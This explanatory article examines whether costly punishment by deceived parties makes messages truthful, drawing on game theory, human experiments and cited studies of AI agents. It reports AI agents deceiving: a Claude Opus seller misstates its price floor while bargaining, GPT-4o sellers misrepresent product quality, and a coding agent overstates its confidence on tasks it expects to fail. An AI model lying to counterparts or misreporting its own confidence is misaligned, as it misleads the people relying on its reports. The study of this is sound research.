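# Costly sanctions against lying and honest reporting among AI agents

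## The question and the games used to study it

A costly sanction is a penalty that the punisher has to pay for. Economists study whether such sanctions keep people honest by letting someone who has believed a lie give up some money to make the liar lose a larger amount. AI agents built on large language models now bargain with each other and hand each other work, so the same question applies to them. If an agent can pay to punish another agent for sending it a false message, do the messages become truthful?

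In one example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, haggled over a loaf of white bread. The seller was told it could always sell the loaf elsewhere for $1.32, which was its floor. The buyer could always get a loaf elsewhere for $2.64, and neither knew the other's figure. In the second round the seller complained that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time", and in the fourth it wrote, "I can't go below $2.30". They settled on $2.30, 32 cents more than the price that would have split the gain evenly. The buyer never learned the seller's true floor, and the rules gave it no way to respond if it had.

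Now suppose the buyer does see the true floor after the deal, and can spend some of its own money to take a larger sum from the seller. Would it spend the money? And would a seller that expected this be more honest about its floor?

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes a planning agent that is assembling a contract review and delegates the indemnification clauses to another agent it found in a registry. That agent advertises this skill, but it runs on a cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose and loses track of which party indemnifies which. The title refers to George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets with hidden quality, in which buyers who cannot tell good from bad pay only for the average, so good sellers leave and the average falls further. Economists have proposed signalling, screening and reputation as remedies, and the paper finds none of them in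 the protocols that agents currently use to call each other. Punishment by the deceived party is another possible remedy.

### The sender-receiver game

Most of the research reduces such exchanges to a game for two players. The *sender* knows a fact, and the *receiver* has to act without knowing it. Play runs in this order:

1. Chance settles the fact, for instance whether a good is of high or low quality, and only the sender sees it.
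2. The sender sends a message about the fact, true or false.
3. The receiver reads the message and acts on it or against it.
4. Both players collect payoffs, which depend on the fact and the action.
5. In the version with punishment, the receiver then learns the fact and may pay a *fee* to impose a *fine* on the sender.

*Truth, trust, and sanctions* (Peeters, Vorsatz and Walzl, 2011) used a very simple version in a laboratory experiment with students. The fact is a letter, A or B, with equal odds. A receiver who picks the right letter gets 5 and the sender gets 1; picking the wrong letter reverses the payoffs. A message is truthful if it matches the fact and a lie otherwise. The receiver "trusts" by picking the action that would be best if the message were true.

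In the punishment stage, the receiver can cut both players' earnings to zero, so punishing costs the receiver everything they have earned. A receiver who believed a lie gives up 1 to take 5 from the sender, while one who picked the right letter would give up 5 to take 1. A receiver can also end up with 1 by disbelieving a true message. Both players then earn the same as after a believed lie, so if receivers punish more often after the lie, they are reacting to the lie and not just to the loss.

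A fixed fee and fine make the arithmetic easier to follow. Take a seller with a poor good to sell, a fee of 2 and a fine of 10:

| What happens | Sender gets | Receiver gets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Truth, no punishment | 4 | 6 |
| Believed lie, no punishment | 8 | 1 |
| Believed lie, receiver pays the fee | −2 | −1 |
| Truth, receiver pays the fee anyway | −6 | 4 |

Lying earns the sender 4 more than telling the truth and costs the receiver 5. If the receiver punishes the lie, the sender ends up with 6 less than honesty would have paid. But punishing also lowers the receiver's payoff from 1 to −1 and recovers none of its loss. A receiver that cares only about its own payoff from this one encounter will therefore not punish, and a sender that knows this can lie safely unless something makes the threat of punishment believable. Economists call the willingness to pay to harm someone who has treated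 you badly, even with nothing to gain, *negative reciprocity*. The bottom row shows how a *false alarm*, a signal that an honest sender has lied, can hurt that sender.

Not every payment by a deceived buyer is a costly sanction in this sense. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a market in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, plays all the sellers and buyers. A seller earns $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by selling a low-quality one as high-quality, which costs the buyer $4. In one version, the seller can back its claim with $8 in escrow, and a buyer who pays $1 to challenge a false claim receives the $8. Challenging therefore turns the deceived buyer's $4 loss into a $3 gain. A perfectly selfish buyer would challenge every false claim backed this way, so these challenges are not evidence of negative reciprocity.

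The punishment stage also assumes that the receiver finds out the truth, which often doesn't happen in practice. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates markets for expert services, where a customer often cannot prove fraud even afterwards. Even a receiver who sees a bad outcome may not be able to tell whether she was lied to. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a coding agent that reports its confidence to a human user, who then delegates the task or does it herself. She sees whether a delegated task succeeded but never what the agent privately expected. The paper proves that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of its two-period game, meaning that at least one player would gain by departing from it alone. If the user took the agent to be honest, she would read a failure as an honest mistake,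 so the agent could bluff without being found out.

### Cheap talk, and why it gets vaguer

Without the punishment stage, the messages are *cheap talk*, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication".

Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a firm that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she reports her ability truthfully and the firm believes her, since a lie would hurt her too. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim to be able, and the firm learns nothing from the claim. The seller in the table is in much the same position. Farrell and Rabin add that there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the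 sender, having no reason to do otherwise, babbles, sending messages unrelated to what they know. They consider this equilibrium an absurd prediction when the players' interests agree and they share a language.

In the letter game of Peeters and his colleagues, one player's gain is always the other's loss. If senders told the truth more than half the time, receivers should always trust them, but then senders should always lie. In the standard analysis, the only equilibrium for selfish players is for senders to tell the truth half the time and receivers to trust them half the time, so the message carries no information. The punishment stage doesn't change this, because selfish players never punish.

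Most real cases lie somewhere between Sally's two situations, and the standard account of them comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Their sender knows a number and, in the usual example, wants the receiver to act as if it were somewhat higher. Precise messages cannot survive this. If the receiver takes the stated number at face value, the sender adds a bit; if the receiver subtracts that bit, the sender adds more. Vague messages can survive. In equilibrium the sender reports, in effect, only which interval the number falls in. The closer the two players' preferences are, the better the receiver does in the most informative equilibrium. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem itself was right.)

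*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) turns this model into a test for language models and calculates how much information the sender can convey. The number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the sender wants the receiver's action to be 0.01 higher than is best for the receiver, the sender's messages can distinguish at most seven intervals. The maximum falls to four intervals at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12.

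The two-interval case shows why vague messages keep the sender honest. The sender can say "low", meaning below 0.26, or "high", meaning above it. The receiver responds with the middle of the interval, 0.13 or 0.63. Suppose the true number is 0.20 and the sender wants an action of 0.32. Saying "high" overshoots that by 0.31, while the honest "low" undershoots it by only 0.19. The sender would benefit from a small exaggeration, but the only one available is too large to be worthwhile. By the same formula, once the sender's bias reaches 0.25, even two intervals are impossible to sustain and the messages carry no information.

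Economists have two other standard ways to make messages more reliable. In one family of models, which Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981, facts are verifiable, so a sender can withhold them but not misstate them. In Kartik's own approach, lying itself lowers the sender's payoff. A costly sanction also penalizes lying, but the receiver decides afterwards whether to impose it. If the sender is sure that the receiver won't, the sanction doesn't deter lying.

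### Lies, broken promises and low contributions

Studies of punishment among agents measure three kinds of bad behaviour, and only lies about facts are misreporting in the strict sense.

A *lie about a fact* misstates something the sender privately knows, whether or not anyone believes it. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying by the accepted meaning of a message and deception by how the audience interprets it, so either can occur without the other. In the letter game, a sender who expects disbelief can mislead the receiver by telling the truth. *Lying on networks* (2020) classifies lies by whom they help or harm. Black lies help the sender and harm the receiver, white lies help the receiver, and spiteful lies harm both. The lie in the table is a black lie, so a selfish sender has a motive to tell it and the receiver has a motive to punish it.

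Lying is hard to measure. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), language-model merchants see only some of a product's true attributes and then write a listing for it. Any attribute they add that the product lacks counts as a fabrication, so a merchant that makes up a claim that happens to be true passes as honest. This is a sensible measure of harm to buyers, but it counts falsehoods rather than lies. Miceli-Barone and colleagues instead gave each transcript to another language model that knew both price limits. It rated honesty from 0 for an outright lie, which was the bread seller's score, to 4 for help given even against the speaker's own interest. A claim that is misleading but technically true gets a 1. The researchers also caution that words like "lying" and "believing" are metaphors when the speaker is a program. That seems right, and the measurements don't depend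 on taking those words literally.

A *broken promise* is an action that departs from what the player announced it would do. In Farrell's cheap talk, firms can make such announcements before deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them. When a firm says it will enter, there is no fact yet for it to misreport. It may mean what it says and then change its mind, so staying out does not show that it was lying when it spoke. Agreements in the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate and then write their orders in secret, raise the same difficulty.

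*Low contributions* occur in the *public goods game* and require no message. In this game, contributions help everyone, but each player earns more by keeping its own money. Suppose four players hold 10 coins each, every coin put in a common pot doubles, and all four share the pot equally. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with 20. A player who keeps its coins while the other three give theirs ends up with 25, without saying anything false. Experiments that let players fine such a free rider help show whether agents will pay to punish, which is half of the question, but not whether punishment makes messages more truthful.

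### What an artificial receiver can be

"Does the receiver punish?" means something different depending on how the receiver works.

Sometimes the agent is a hand-written rule. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) models a network of deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators, where the modeller defines investigators to tell the truth and pay a cost to verify what others claim. The receivers in two of the studies above are also rules. Hasani Balyani and colleagues use a statistical procedure that turns each message into a best estimate, and the user in *The Confidence Game* delegates whenever her estimate of success passes a threshold. Neither receiver can punish. Researchers can use rules to test how senders fare against a receiver that is certain to pay, but not to find out whether a receiver would choose to pay.

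A receiver can also be a program that learns its policy by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, gets a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a buyer this way, starting from Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Each training step played 64 bargaining scenarios 16 times each, ranked the 16 results for each scenario by the buyer's profit, and adjusted the model towards the better ones. A reward like this includes nothing for satisfying a grudge, so a sanction fee deducted from it would be a loss unless punishment brought better offers later and those also counted towards the reward.

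The remaining possibility is a prompted language model, such as the GPT-4o buyers of Lei and colleagues. The model gets its role, the rules and a memory of earlier rounds as text, and replies with a purchase, a rating or, where the rules allow, a challenge. Nobody trained it for this game. Its behaviour comes from the human writing it learned from, which includes a good deal about revenge, from its developer's later training and from the wording of the prompt. Researchers therefore need an experiment to find out whether such a model will pay to punish a liar, because they cannot predict this from the payoff table alone.

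These kinds can overlap. The trained buyer in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' game, for example, is a language model that was further trained for profit. That training might weaken any habit of retaliation the model had learned from human text, but the game had no punishment stage to test this.

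## When the threat of a costly sanction makes truth-telling pay

A fine of 10 exceeds the 4 that a seller gains by lying, but the buyer must pay a fee of 2 to impose it. In the payoff table, a selfish buyer who will never meet the seller again keeps 1 by letting a lie pass and ends up with −1 by punishing it, so this buyer won't punish. Game theorists solve such a game by working backward from the last move, and the seller can do the same before speaking. Expecting no fine, the seller lies because lying earns 8 and telling the truth earns 4.

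A bigger fine changes nothing here, because the buyer would still be choosing between payoffs of 1 and −1. A warning doesn't help either, because "I will punish you if you lie" is itself cheap talk. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) apply the same reasoning to a public goods game with a second stage in which players can fine each other. Selfish players never pay to punish, so they contribute the same amount as they would without the second stage.

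One pair of plans seems to escape this. The buyer plans to punish every lie, and the seller plans to tell the truth. Neither would gain by changing its plan alone, since a lie would bring a fine and the buyer never has to pay, so this is an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. Economists still reject it because the buyer would no longer want to punish if the seller actually lied. They require plans that remain best at every point the game could reach, which they call a *subgame perfect* equilibrium. A threat that passes this test is a *credible threat*. If the buyer had a credible threat that worked every time, the seller would never lie, and the buyer would never pay the fee and would earn 6 instead of 1.

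### How many receivers have to punish

Suppose now that some buyers would pay, for whatever reason. Let *q* be the share of buyers who pay the fee once they conclude that the seller lied, *F* the fine, and *G* the gain from a lie. Let *d* be the chance that a buyer detects a lie, and *f* the chance of a false alarm when the seller was honest. A seller who meets a random buyer and cares about average earnings can expect:

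- from telling the truth, 4 − *qfF*
- from lying, 4 + *G* − *qdF*

Truth pays at least as well as lying when

*q*(*d* − *f*)*F* ≥ *G*.

With a gain of 4, a fine of 10, a detection rate of 0.8 and no false alarms, the left side is 8*q*, so at least half of all buyers must be willing to punish. If one honest message in ten sets off a false alarm, the left side falls to 7*q* and the required share rises to about 0.57. The fine deters lying only to the extent that *d* exceeds *f*, because a seller who is likely to be fined even when honest has less to gain from honesty. The table gives some other cases.

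| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of punishers needed, fine of 10 | Share needed, fine of 20 | Honest seller's average loss at that share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | impossible | 1.00 | 6.00 |

Larger fines can make up for a shortage of punishers, but using them to make up for poor detection hurts honest sellers. When the fine is just large enough to make truth-telling pay, an honest seller loses *Gf*/(*d* − *f*) on average, whether many buyers impose small fines or a few impose large ones. In the last row, the honest seller loses 6 on average from a sale worth 4, and would do better to stay out of the market. If staying out is worth nothing, honest sellers of poor goods remain only if false alarms are at most half as frequent as detected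 lies. Experiments discussed later examine how detection errors affect real people's honesty.

All of these figures assume that buyers believe the message. Suppose half of them disbelieve any praise of the good, and a seller who meets one of these buyers earns 4, the same as an honest seller. A lie then gains only 2 on average. With a detection rate of 0.8 and no false alarms, a quarter of buyers willing to punish would be enough to deter lying. This assumes that buyers who disbelieve the lie punish as readily as those who believe it, which is doubtful. Sanctions can also partly offset their own effect, because if they make sellers more honest, buyers have better reason to believe what sellers say, and a lie then gains more.

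### A taste for punishing liars

The obvious candidates to punish liars are people who want to punish. Economists disagree about whether these people react to an unequal result or to the intention behind it, and a lie can involve one without the other.

Fehr and Schmidt's theory is about results. In a two-player game, a player's utility is its own payoff, minus α times the amount by which the other player is ahead, or minus β times the amount by which the other is behind. They assume that β is between 0 and 1 and no larger than α, so people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead. If a deceived buyer does nothing, the buyer gets 1 and the seller gets 8, so the buyer's utility is 1 − 7α. If the buyer pays the fee to punish the seller, the buyer gets −1 and the seller gets −2, so the buyer's utility is −1 − β. The buyer therefore punishes if 7α is greater than 2 + β. For a buyer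 who doesn't mind being ahead, α has to exceed about 0.29.

Fehr and Schmidt estimate how common such people are from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. People who reject low offers are paying to take money from the proposer. To fit the usual pattern of rejections, Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. A player who is behind would give up a dollar to take $1.25 from the other if their α is 4, or to take $2 if it is 1. The fee in our table takes 5 from the seller for each unit spent, so everybody except the 30% with an α of 0 would pay it. That makes *q* 0.7, which is above both 0.5 and 0.57.

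This is a rough prediction. Fehr and Schmidt picked round numbers to match behaviour in a game where nobody lies, and they call their own comparison across games crude. But the mechanism has decent support from public goods games. They prove that one player who dislikes being behind strongly enough, and who is willing to contribute when others do, can lead a group of otherwise selfish players to contribute everything. With four players and an α of 4, this player must be able to take a unit from a free rider for less than about 0.27 units of its own money. In the Fehr and Gächter experiment they were trying to explain, roughly 80% of participants contributed everything in the final round when punishment was possible, while most of the same people contributed little or nothing in the final round without it. No rounds followed, so punishers' hope of better behaviour later can't explain why the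 threat still worked.

For our purposes, the theory's weakness is that its formula has no term for lying. If a seller sincerely believes that a poor good is a good one and says so, the buyer still ends up with 1 and the seller with 8, and an inequity-averse buyer punishes just as readily as if the seller had lied. In the deterrence condition, this honest mistake counts towards *f*. The same buyer would not punish a lie that they saw through and that left the payoffs equal. The letter game of Peeters and his colleagues can test the two accounts against each other, because a believed lie and a disbelieved truth lead to the same payoffs, so inequity aversion predicts the same rate of punishment after both.

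Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, bases fairness on intentions instead. People in his model are kind to anyone who treats them kindly and try to harm anyone who means them harm, so a player's payoff depends partly on what it believes the other player intended. This makes the mathematics harder, which is partly why Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out. In *A Theory of Reciprocity* (2001), people judge an action by both its consequences and the intention behind it. Under either theory, the honest but mistaken seller should fare better than the liar, as an effective sanction against lying requires.

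Fehr and Schmidt report some evidence that intentions matter. In an ultimatum game that Blount ran in 1995, a random device generated the offers for some responders, and the proposer chose them for others. Some people rejected unequal offers even from the random device, so unequal results bother people even when nobody chose them. But responders demanded significantly more when the proposer had made the choice. Other experiments that Fehr and Schmidt cite found no such difference. They also point out that their α can stand for a dislike of bad intentions, since people usually infer intentions from unequal results. This is a fair defence for most games, but it doesn't help with a sincere mistake.

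Rabin's model covers games in which two players move at the same time, but punishment comes after a lie. This order matters a good deal. Fehr and Schmidt note that when players take turns in a prisoner's dilemma, his model allows an equilibrium in which the second player cooperates even after the first has defected, which people almost never do. *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (2004) extends his approach to games played in stages, letting players revise their views of each other's intentions after each move. A buyer can then think well of a seller until it discovers that the seller lied.

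The theories also disagree about the effect of large stakes. If every payoff in our table were a thousand times larger, Fehr and Schmidt's buyers would behave the same way, because their formula depends only on the ratios between payoffs. In Rabin's model, when payoffs are large, the equilibria are close to those without fairness motives. A threat of revenge could therefore, in his model, keep a seller honest when selling a loaf of bread but not when negotiating a large contract.

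Imperfect detection creates another difficulty for buyers who care about intentions. Suppose one seller in ten lies, and again take a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Out of a hundred sellers, buyers correctly detect eight liars and wrongly suspect nine honest sellers, so more than half of the alarms are false. If deterrence worked perfectly, every alarm would be false. A buyer who understands this and wants to punish only real liars has good reason to hesitate, and if enough buyers hesitate, lying becomes profitable again. Some lying will therefore probably persist with this kind of punisher.

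None of this automatically applies to a program. A buyer that learns by trial and error from its own profit has an α of zero. Its designer could raise α to one half by making the reward the buyer's profit minus half of any amount by which the seller is ahead. After a believed lie, doing nothing would then score −2.5 and paying the fee would score −1, so the buyer would learn to pay. A prompted language model has no α that a designer can set.

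### Repeated play

*Why social preferences matter* distinguishes reciprocity, where a person retaliates with nothing to gain, from retaliation in repeated dealings, where people expect to benefit later. That expectation can lead even a selfish buyer to pay the fee.

An honest deal for the poor good is worth 6 to the buyer and a believed lie is worth 1, so every lie that punishment prevents is worth 5. The fee is 2. If the two will meet once more, paying is worthwhile when it raises the chance of honesty at that meeting by at least 40 percentage points. Over ten more meetings, a rise of 4 points at each would be enough. In general, the rise multiplied by the expected number of later meetings has to be at least 0.4. If there is always a 90% chance of another meeting, the buyer can expect nine more, and needs a rise of about 4.4 points. (These are meetings at which the seller has a poor good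 to sell. If half of its goods are poor, the required rise doubles.)

In a large market, this condition often won't hold. Suppose the buyer has only a one in twenty chance of meeting this seller again. Even if the fine made the seller completely honest, that would be worth 0.25 to the buyer on average, which is less than the fee of 2. The rest of the benefit goes to other buyers, each of whom would rather someone else paid the fee.

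The threat of punishment can also fail when the buyer and seller know which meeting will be their last. A selfish buyer won't punish at the last meeting, so the seller will lie there whatever has happened before. Punishing at the meeting before last therefore can't deter that lie, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting, back to the first. This reasoning fails if the seller isn't sure that the buyer is selfish. Arghal and colleagues trace this idea to work from 1982 by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts, who showed that a player may imitate a different type of player to build a reputation. Here a selfish buyer could pay the fee early on to pass for one who enjoys punishing liars. A few buyers who really do enjoy it can therefore make the threats of many others believable.

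A user can also respond to a lie without paying a fee, by no longer listening or by taking her business elsewhere, so paying the fee has to be better than these options too. In the game that Arghal and colleagues study, the user's only response is to stop delegating tasks to an agent she no longer trusts. They put a language model in the agent's role and told it the true probability that it would succeed at each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that reports like these destroy 68% of the gains from delegation. A user who understands how the agent distorts its reports can recover some of this loss, but 71% of it can't be recovered because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. Another drawback of not delegating in their game is that the user never learns whether the agent would have succeeded.

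The user can disbelieve the agent without paying a fee, but disbelief is a poor replacement for honest messages. A sanction that produced honest reports could therefore be worth a fee even where the user can walk away. The game doesn't test this, because the agent is paid whether the task succeeds or fails and the user cannot take the payment back.

### Commitment in advance

The remaining way to make a threat credible is to remove the selfish buyer's chance to decide again after the lie. If the buyer could commit beforehand to punishing lies, the seller would tell the truth and the buyer would earn 6 instead of 1. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the buyer would pay the fee on one honest deal in ten and still earn 5.8 on average.

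People find it hard to make a threat of punishment credible on their own, because they can always reconsider and everybody knows it. They get around this by handing the decision to somebody else, through a contract or a court.

A program can commit itself to punishing lies, at least in principle. For example, a buyer could be a few lines of code that compare the seller's message with the facts and, if they differ, pay the fee to punish the seller. The code would do this whether or not the punishment was worth the fee. A seller that can read the code and knows it will run doesn't have to guess at the buyer's temper or plans, even if the two meet only once and the buyer's owner is entirely selfish. The code could also punish lies at random, with a probability just high enough to deter them, whereas a person would have trouble convincing anyone that they would punish with an exact probability.

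All of this works only if the seller can inspect the rule in the buyer's source code and knows that the owner is running that same version. Otherwise, the buyer's description of its code is cheap talk again, because the owner would like to run a version that never punishes while every seller believes that it does. The seller must then go back to estimating *q*, now the share of such programs that really contain the rule. It could look at the buyer's past behaviour, but then the threat would rest on reputation rather than on the code.

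The rule must also stay fixed until after the sanction, so the commitment has to bind the program's owner as well as the program. An owner who can still edit the program or cancel the payment after a lie faces the original choice between 1 and −1, and will step in to prevent the sanction.

Further training can remove the rule even if nobody intends it to. Suppose Miceli-Barone and colleagues had added a punishment stage to the game in which they trained their buyer for profit. If several runs of a scenario contained the same lie, the runs in which the buyer paid the fee to punish it would rank lower, and training would teach the buyer not to pay. The benefit of punishing would appear only if sellers noticed the buyer's habits and became more honest during training.

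The same problem limits a buyer that has successfully committed to punishing lies. Against a seller that lies regardless, the buyer pays the fee every time without changing the seller's behavior. Suppose detection is perfect, and a share *s* of sellers read the rule and respond to it while the rest go on lying. The committed buyer earns 6 from each responsive seller and −1 from each of the others, compared with 1 from every seller if it never punishes. Committing does at least as well as never punishing if *s* is at least 2/7, or about 29%.

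A prompted language model is a less credible commitment than the few lines of code. The seller might read the whole prompt, including an instruction to punish every lie, and still not know what the model will do, because no one can predict its decision from the prompt as they could from a simple rule. In this respect, the model is more like the person who makes a vow. A developer could restore the commitment by letting the model negotiate and having separate, fixed code pay the fee, provided that the code can establish whether the message was true.

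### Lying costs fixed from outside

In some models the penalty for lying is automatic, so nobody has to make a threat credible. In Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the sender's penalty depends only on the truth and on what the sender claims. It might come from random audits, the effort of faking the accounts or a dislike of lying. The receiver makes no decision about the penalty and pays no fee for it. At any fixed level of the penalty, however high, messages in this model are not honest.

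Some exaggeration remains in Kartik's model because the penalty grows with the size of the lie and is almost zero for tiny lies. Suppose the receiver takes claims at face value, each unit of exaggeration is worth 1 to the sender, and the penalty is 10 times the square of the exaggeration. Overstating by 0.01 then gains the sender 0.01 and brings a penalty of 0.001. The sender does best by exaggerating by 0.05, and doubling the penalty only reduces this to 0.025. A flat fine of 10 for any lie, as in our table, deters small lies too because they incur the full fine.

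Receivers who understand the sender's incentives will subtract the exaggeration they expect, so a sender who told the plain truth would look worse than it is. Almost every sender therefore inflates its claim and incurs the penalty, even though the receiver isn't systematically fooled. Kartik gives the example of stock analysts, who tend to recommend a company's shares too warmly when their firm has an underwriting relationship with it. If there is a highest possible claim, senders near the top can't exaggerate enough to stand out, so they bunch together on that claim and the receiver can't fully tell them apart. Messages approach the truth only as the penalty grows without limit. When the penalty is close to zero, nearly all senders fall into a few broad groups, much as in Crawford and Sobel's cheap talk.

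Kartik also shows that gullible receivers can act as a lying cost. If the sender wants an action only slightly higher than the truth warrants, a wild exaggeration will push a gullible receiver further than the sender wants. If a fifth of receivers are gullible, the effect is the same as a lying cost with an intensity of a quarter. This protection disappears when the sender always wants the highest possible action, as the seller in the table does, because gullible receivers then reward the biggest lie most.

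Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, ask whether it works better to penalize saying something false or leaving the receiver with a false belief. American law does both. The securities regulator can penalize a company for a material misstatement even if no investor relied on it, while damages at trial usually depend on the loss that the misstatement caused. In their model, the sender has a private estimate of some quantity, but language is imperfect, so the literally correct message contains a random error. For instance, a job applicant's grades reflect ability only roughly. The penalty for lying grows with the distance between the message sent and the literally correct one, and the penalty for deception grows with the distance between the receiver's resulting belief and the sender's own.

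If the only penalty is for lying, the sender passes on all of the random error. Raising that penalty reduces exaggeration but doesn't make the message more informative. A penalty for deception gives the sender a reason to correct for the error, so the message becomes more informative. But the receiver then gives the message more weight, which increases the sender's temptation to exaggerate.

Their results on the sender's own welfare are less obvious. When the deception penalty is low, a higher lying penalty makes the sender better off. If there is no deception penalty and the receiver's estimate rises by half a unit for each unit added to the report, a sender facing a lying penalty of 1 exaggerates by 0.5 and incurs an average penalty of 0.125. At a lying penalty of 2, it exaggerates by 0.25 and incurs an average penalty of 0.0625. The receiver discounts the exaggeration in both cases, so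 the sender gains nothing from it on average and benefits from exaggerating less and being penalized less. When the deception penalty is high, raising the lying penalty helps the sender up to a point and then hurts, because it also penalizes departures from literal wording that the sender makes to be better understood. Raising the deception penalty always leaves the sender worse off.

Bertomeu and Cheynel then look for penalties that make the message fully informative with the smallest loss to the sender. A tiny lying penalty combined with any deception penalty comes close to full information, but the exaggeration and the sender's losses grow without limit, and a sender who could stay silent would probably do so. Very high penalties for deception with moderate ones for lying achieve full information while keeping the sender's losses bounded. A third scheme reduces the losses further by penalizing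 messages most heavily when they are both false and misleading, and reducing the penalty for falsehoods that mislead nobody. In the limit, the sender's expected loss falls to zero. These results hold for equilibria in which the report changes in proportion to what the sender knows, and Bertomeu and Cheynel leave open whether other equilibria would do better.

A buyer who pays the fee only after falling for a false message imposes something close to that last kind of penalty. If buyers had already learned to discount everything sellers say, the seller in the table might even welcome this penalty, since it could no longer earn the 8 from a believed lie.

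## Human receivers who pay to punish a lie

Economists have used real money to test whether people will pay to punish someone who deceived them. In one of the two main designs, the sender announces a move and may then make a different one, so a false message is a broken promise. In the other, the sender reports a fact that only they know.

### Punishing a broken promise

Brandts and Charness (2003), in *Truth or Consequences*, had 212 people at the University of California, Berkeley, play a game in three stages:

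1. The sender announces one of two moves, which we can call the generous move and the selfish move. The announcement does not bind the sender.
2. The sender makes one of the two moves. At the same time, the receiver either joins in or opts out.
3. A receiver who joined in may pay to punish a selfish move or to reward a generous one.

| Outcome | Sender gets | Receiver gets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Receiver opts out | 2 | 2 |
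| Generous move | 6 | 9 |
| Generous move, receiver rewards it | 8 | 7 |
| Selfish move | 12 | 3 |
| Selfish move, receiver punishes it | 2 | 2 |

Each unit was worth $1.50, so the fee for punishing was $1.50 and the fine was $15, nearly as much as the $16 participants earned on average from the whole session. Everyone played once in each role, with a different partner each time, and learned nothing about the result of the first game before finishing the second. A coin toss decided which game counted for money. Since no pair met again, punishers could not hope for better treatment later.

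A selfish sender has a reason to announce the generous move, because a receiver who expects the selfish one might opt out. The reason is weak because opting out and punishing lead to the same payoffs, so a receiver loses nothing by joining in and waiting to see what the sender does. Brandts and Charness deliberately chose these payoffs. A false announcement takes no option away from the receiver, so if receivers punish more often after one, they are not reacting to having fewer choices.

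The experiment collected receivers' decisions in two ways. The first five sessions used the *strategy method*, in which receivers who had joined in wrote down how they would respond to each of the sender's two possible moves before learning which one the sender had made. Three further sessions used the *direct-response method*, in which receivers learned the sender's move before responding.

| | Strategy method (118 people) | Direct response (94 people) |
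|---|---:|---:|
| Senders who announced the generous move | 76 (64%) | 69 (73%) |
| Of these, senders who then made the selfish move | 25 (33%) | 16 (23%) |
| Receivers who punished a selfish move after a generous announcement | 19 of 69 (28%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Receivers who punished a selfish move after a selfish announcement | 5 of 40 (12%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |

With both methods, deception more than doubled the punishment rate, although the selfish move and the receiver's options were the same either way. The samples are small, and each difference is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which assumes beforehand that deception can only increase punishment. In a two-sided test, each p-value would be about 0.07. When Brandts and Charness pooled the sessions, the difference was significant in a two-sided test too (p = 0.04).

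Theories in which people care only about payoffs cannot predict this difference. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, a receiver who accepts the selfish outcome has a utility of 3 − 9α, and one who punishes it has a utility of 2. Anyone with an α above one ninth should therefore punish. Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumed distribution of α, 70% of people would do so, whatever the sender announced. The actual punishment rates were all lower and depended on the announcement. Theories based on intentions cannot predict the difference either if they define a sender's kindness only by the payoffs that the sender's move makes possible, since the announcement doesn't change those payoffs.

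Brandts and Charness conclude that people dislike being misled even when it costs them nothing. Disappointment could also explain the result. A receiver who hears the generous announcement may expect 9 and then gets 3, while one who hears the selfish announcement already expects 3. Brandts and Charness suggest that a model could link the urge to punish to this change in expectations. Every broken promise in their experiment was also an unpleasant surprise, so the experiment cannot separate anger at one from anger at the other.

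Punishment rates were about twice as high with direct responses as with the strategy method. Brandts and Charness suspect that discovering a real deception provokes stronger feelings than imagining one. This is plausible, though they had found no difference between the two methods in earlier games that involved no dishonesty. Different people also took part in the two sets of sessions, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

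The choice of method affects which human figure to compare with AI agents. A rule that a programmer writes in advance is like an answer under the strategy method, and so is a language model's answer when a researcher asks what it would do if a partner deceived it. For both, the human figure of 28% is the fairer comparison. For a model that has just discovered a deception during play, 56% is the better comparison, although that figure comes from only sixteen cases.

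Both figures may be low for people, because the instructions openly permitted false announcements. *Retribution in a Cheap-Talk Experiment* (Brandts and Charness, 1999), an early draft covering the first five sessions, suggests for this reason that the punishment rates may be a sort of lower bound. Receivers might punish lying more where a rule or custom forbids it.

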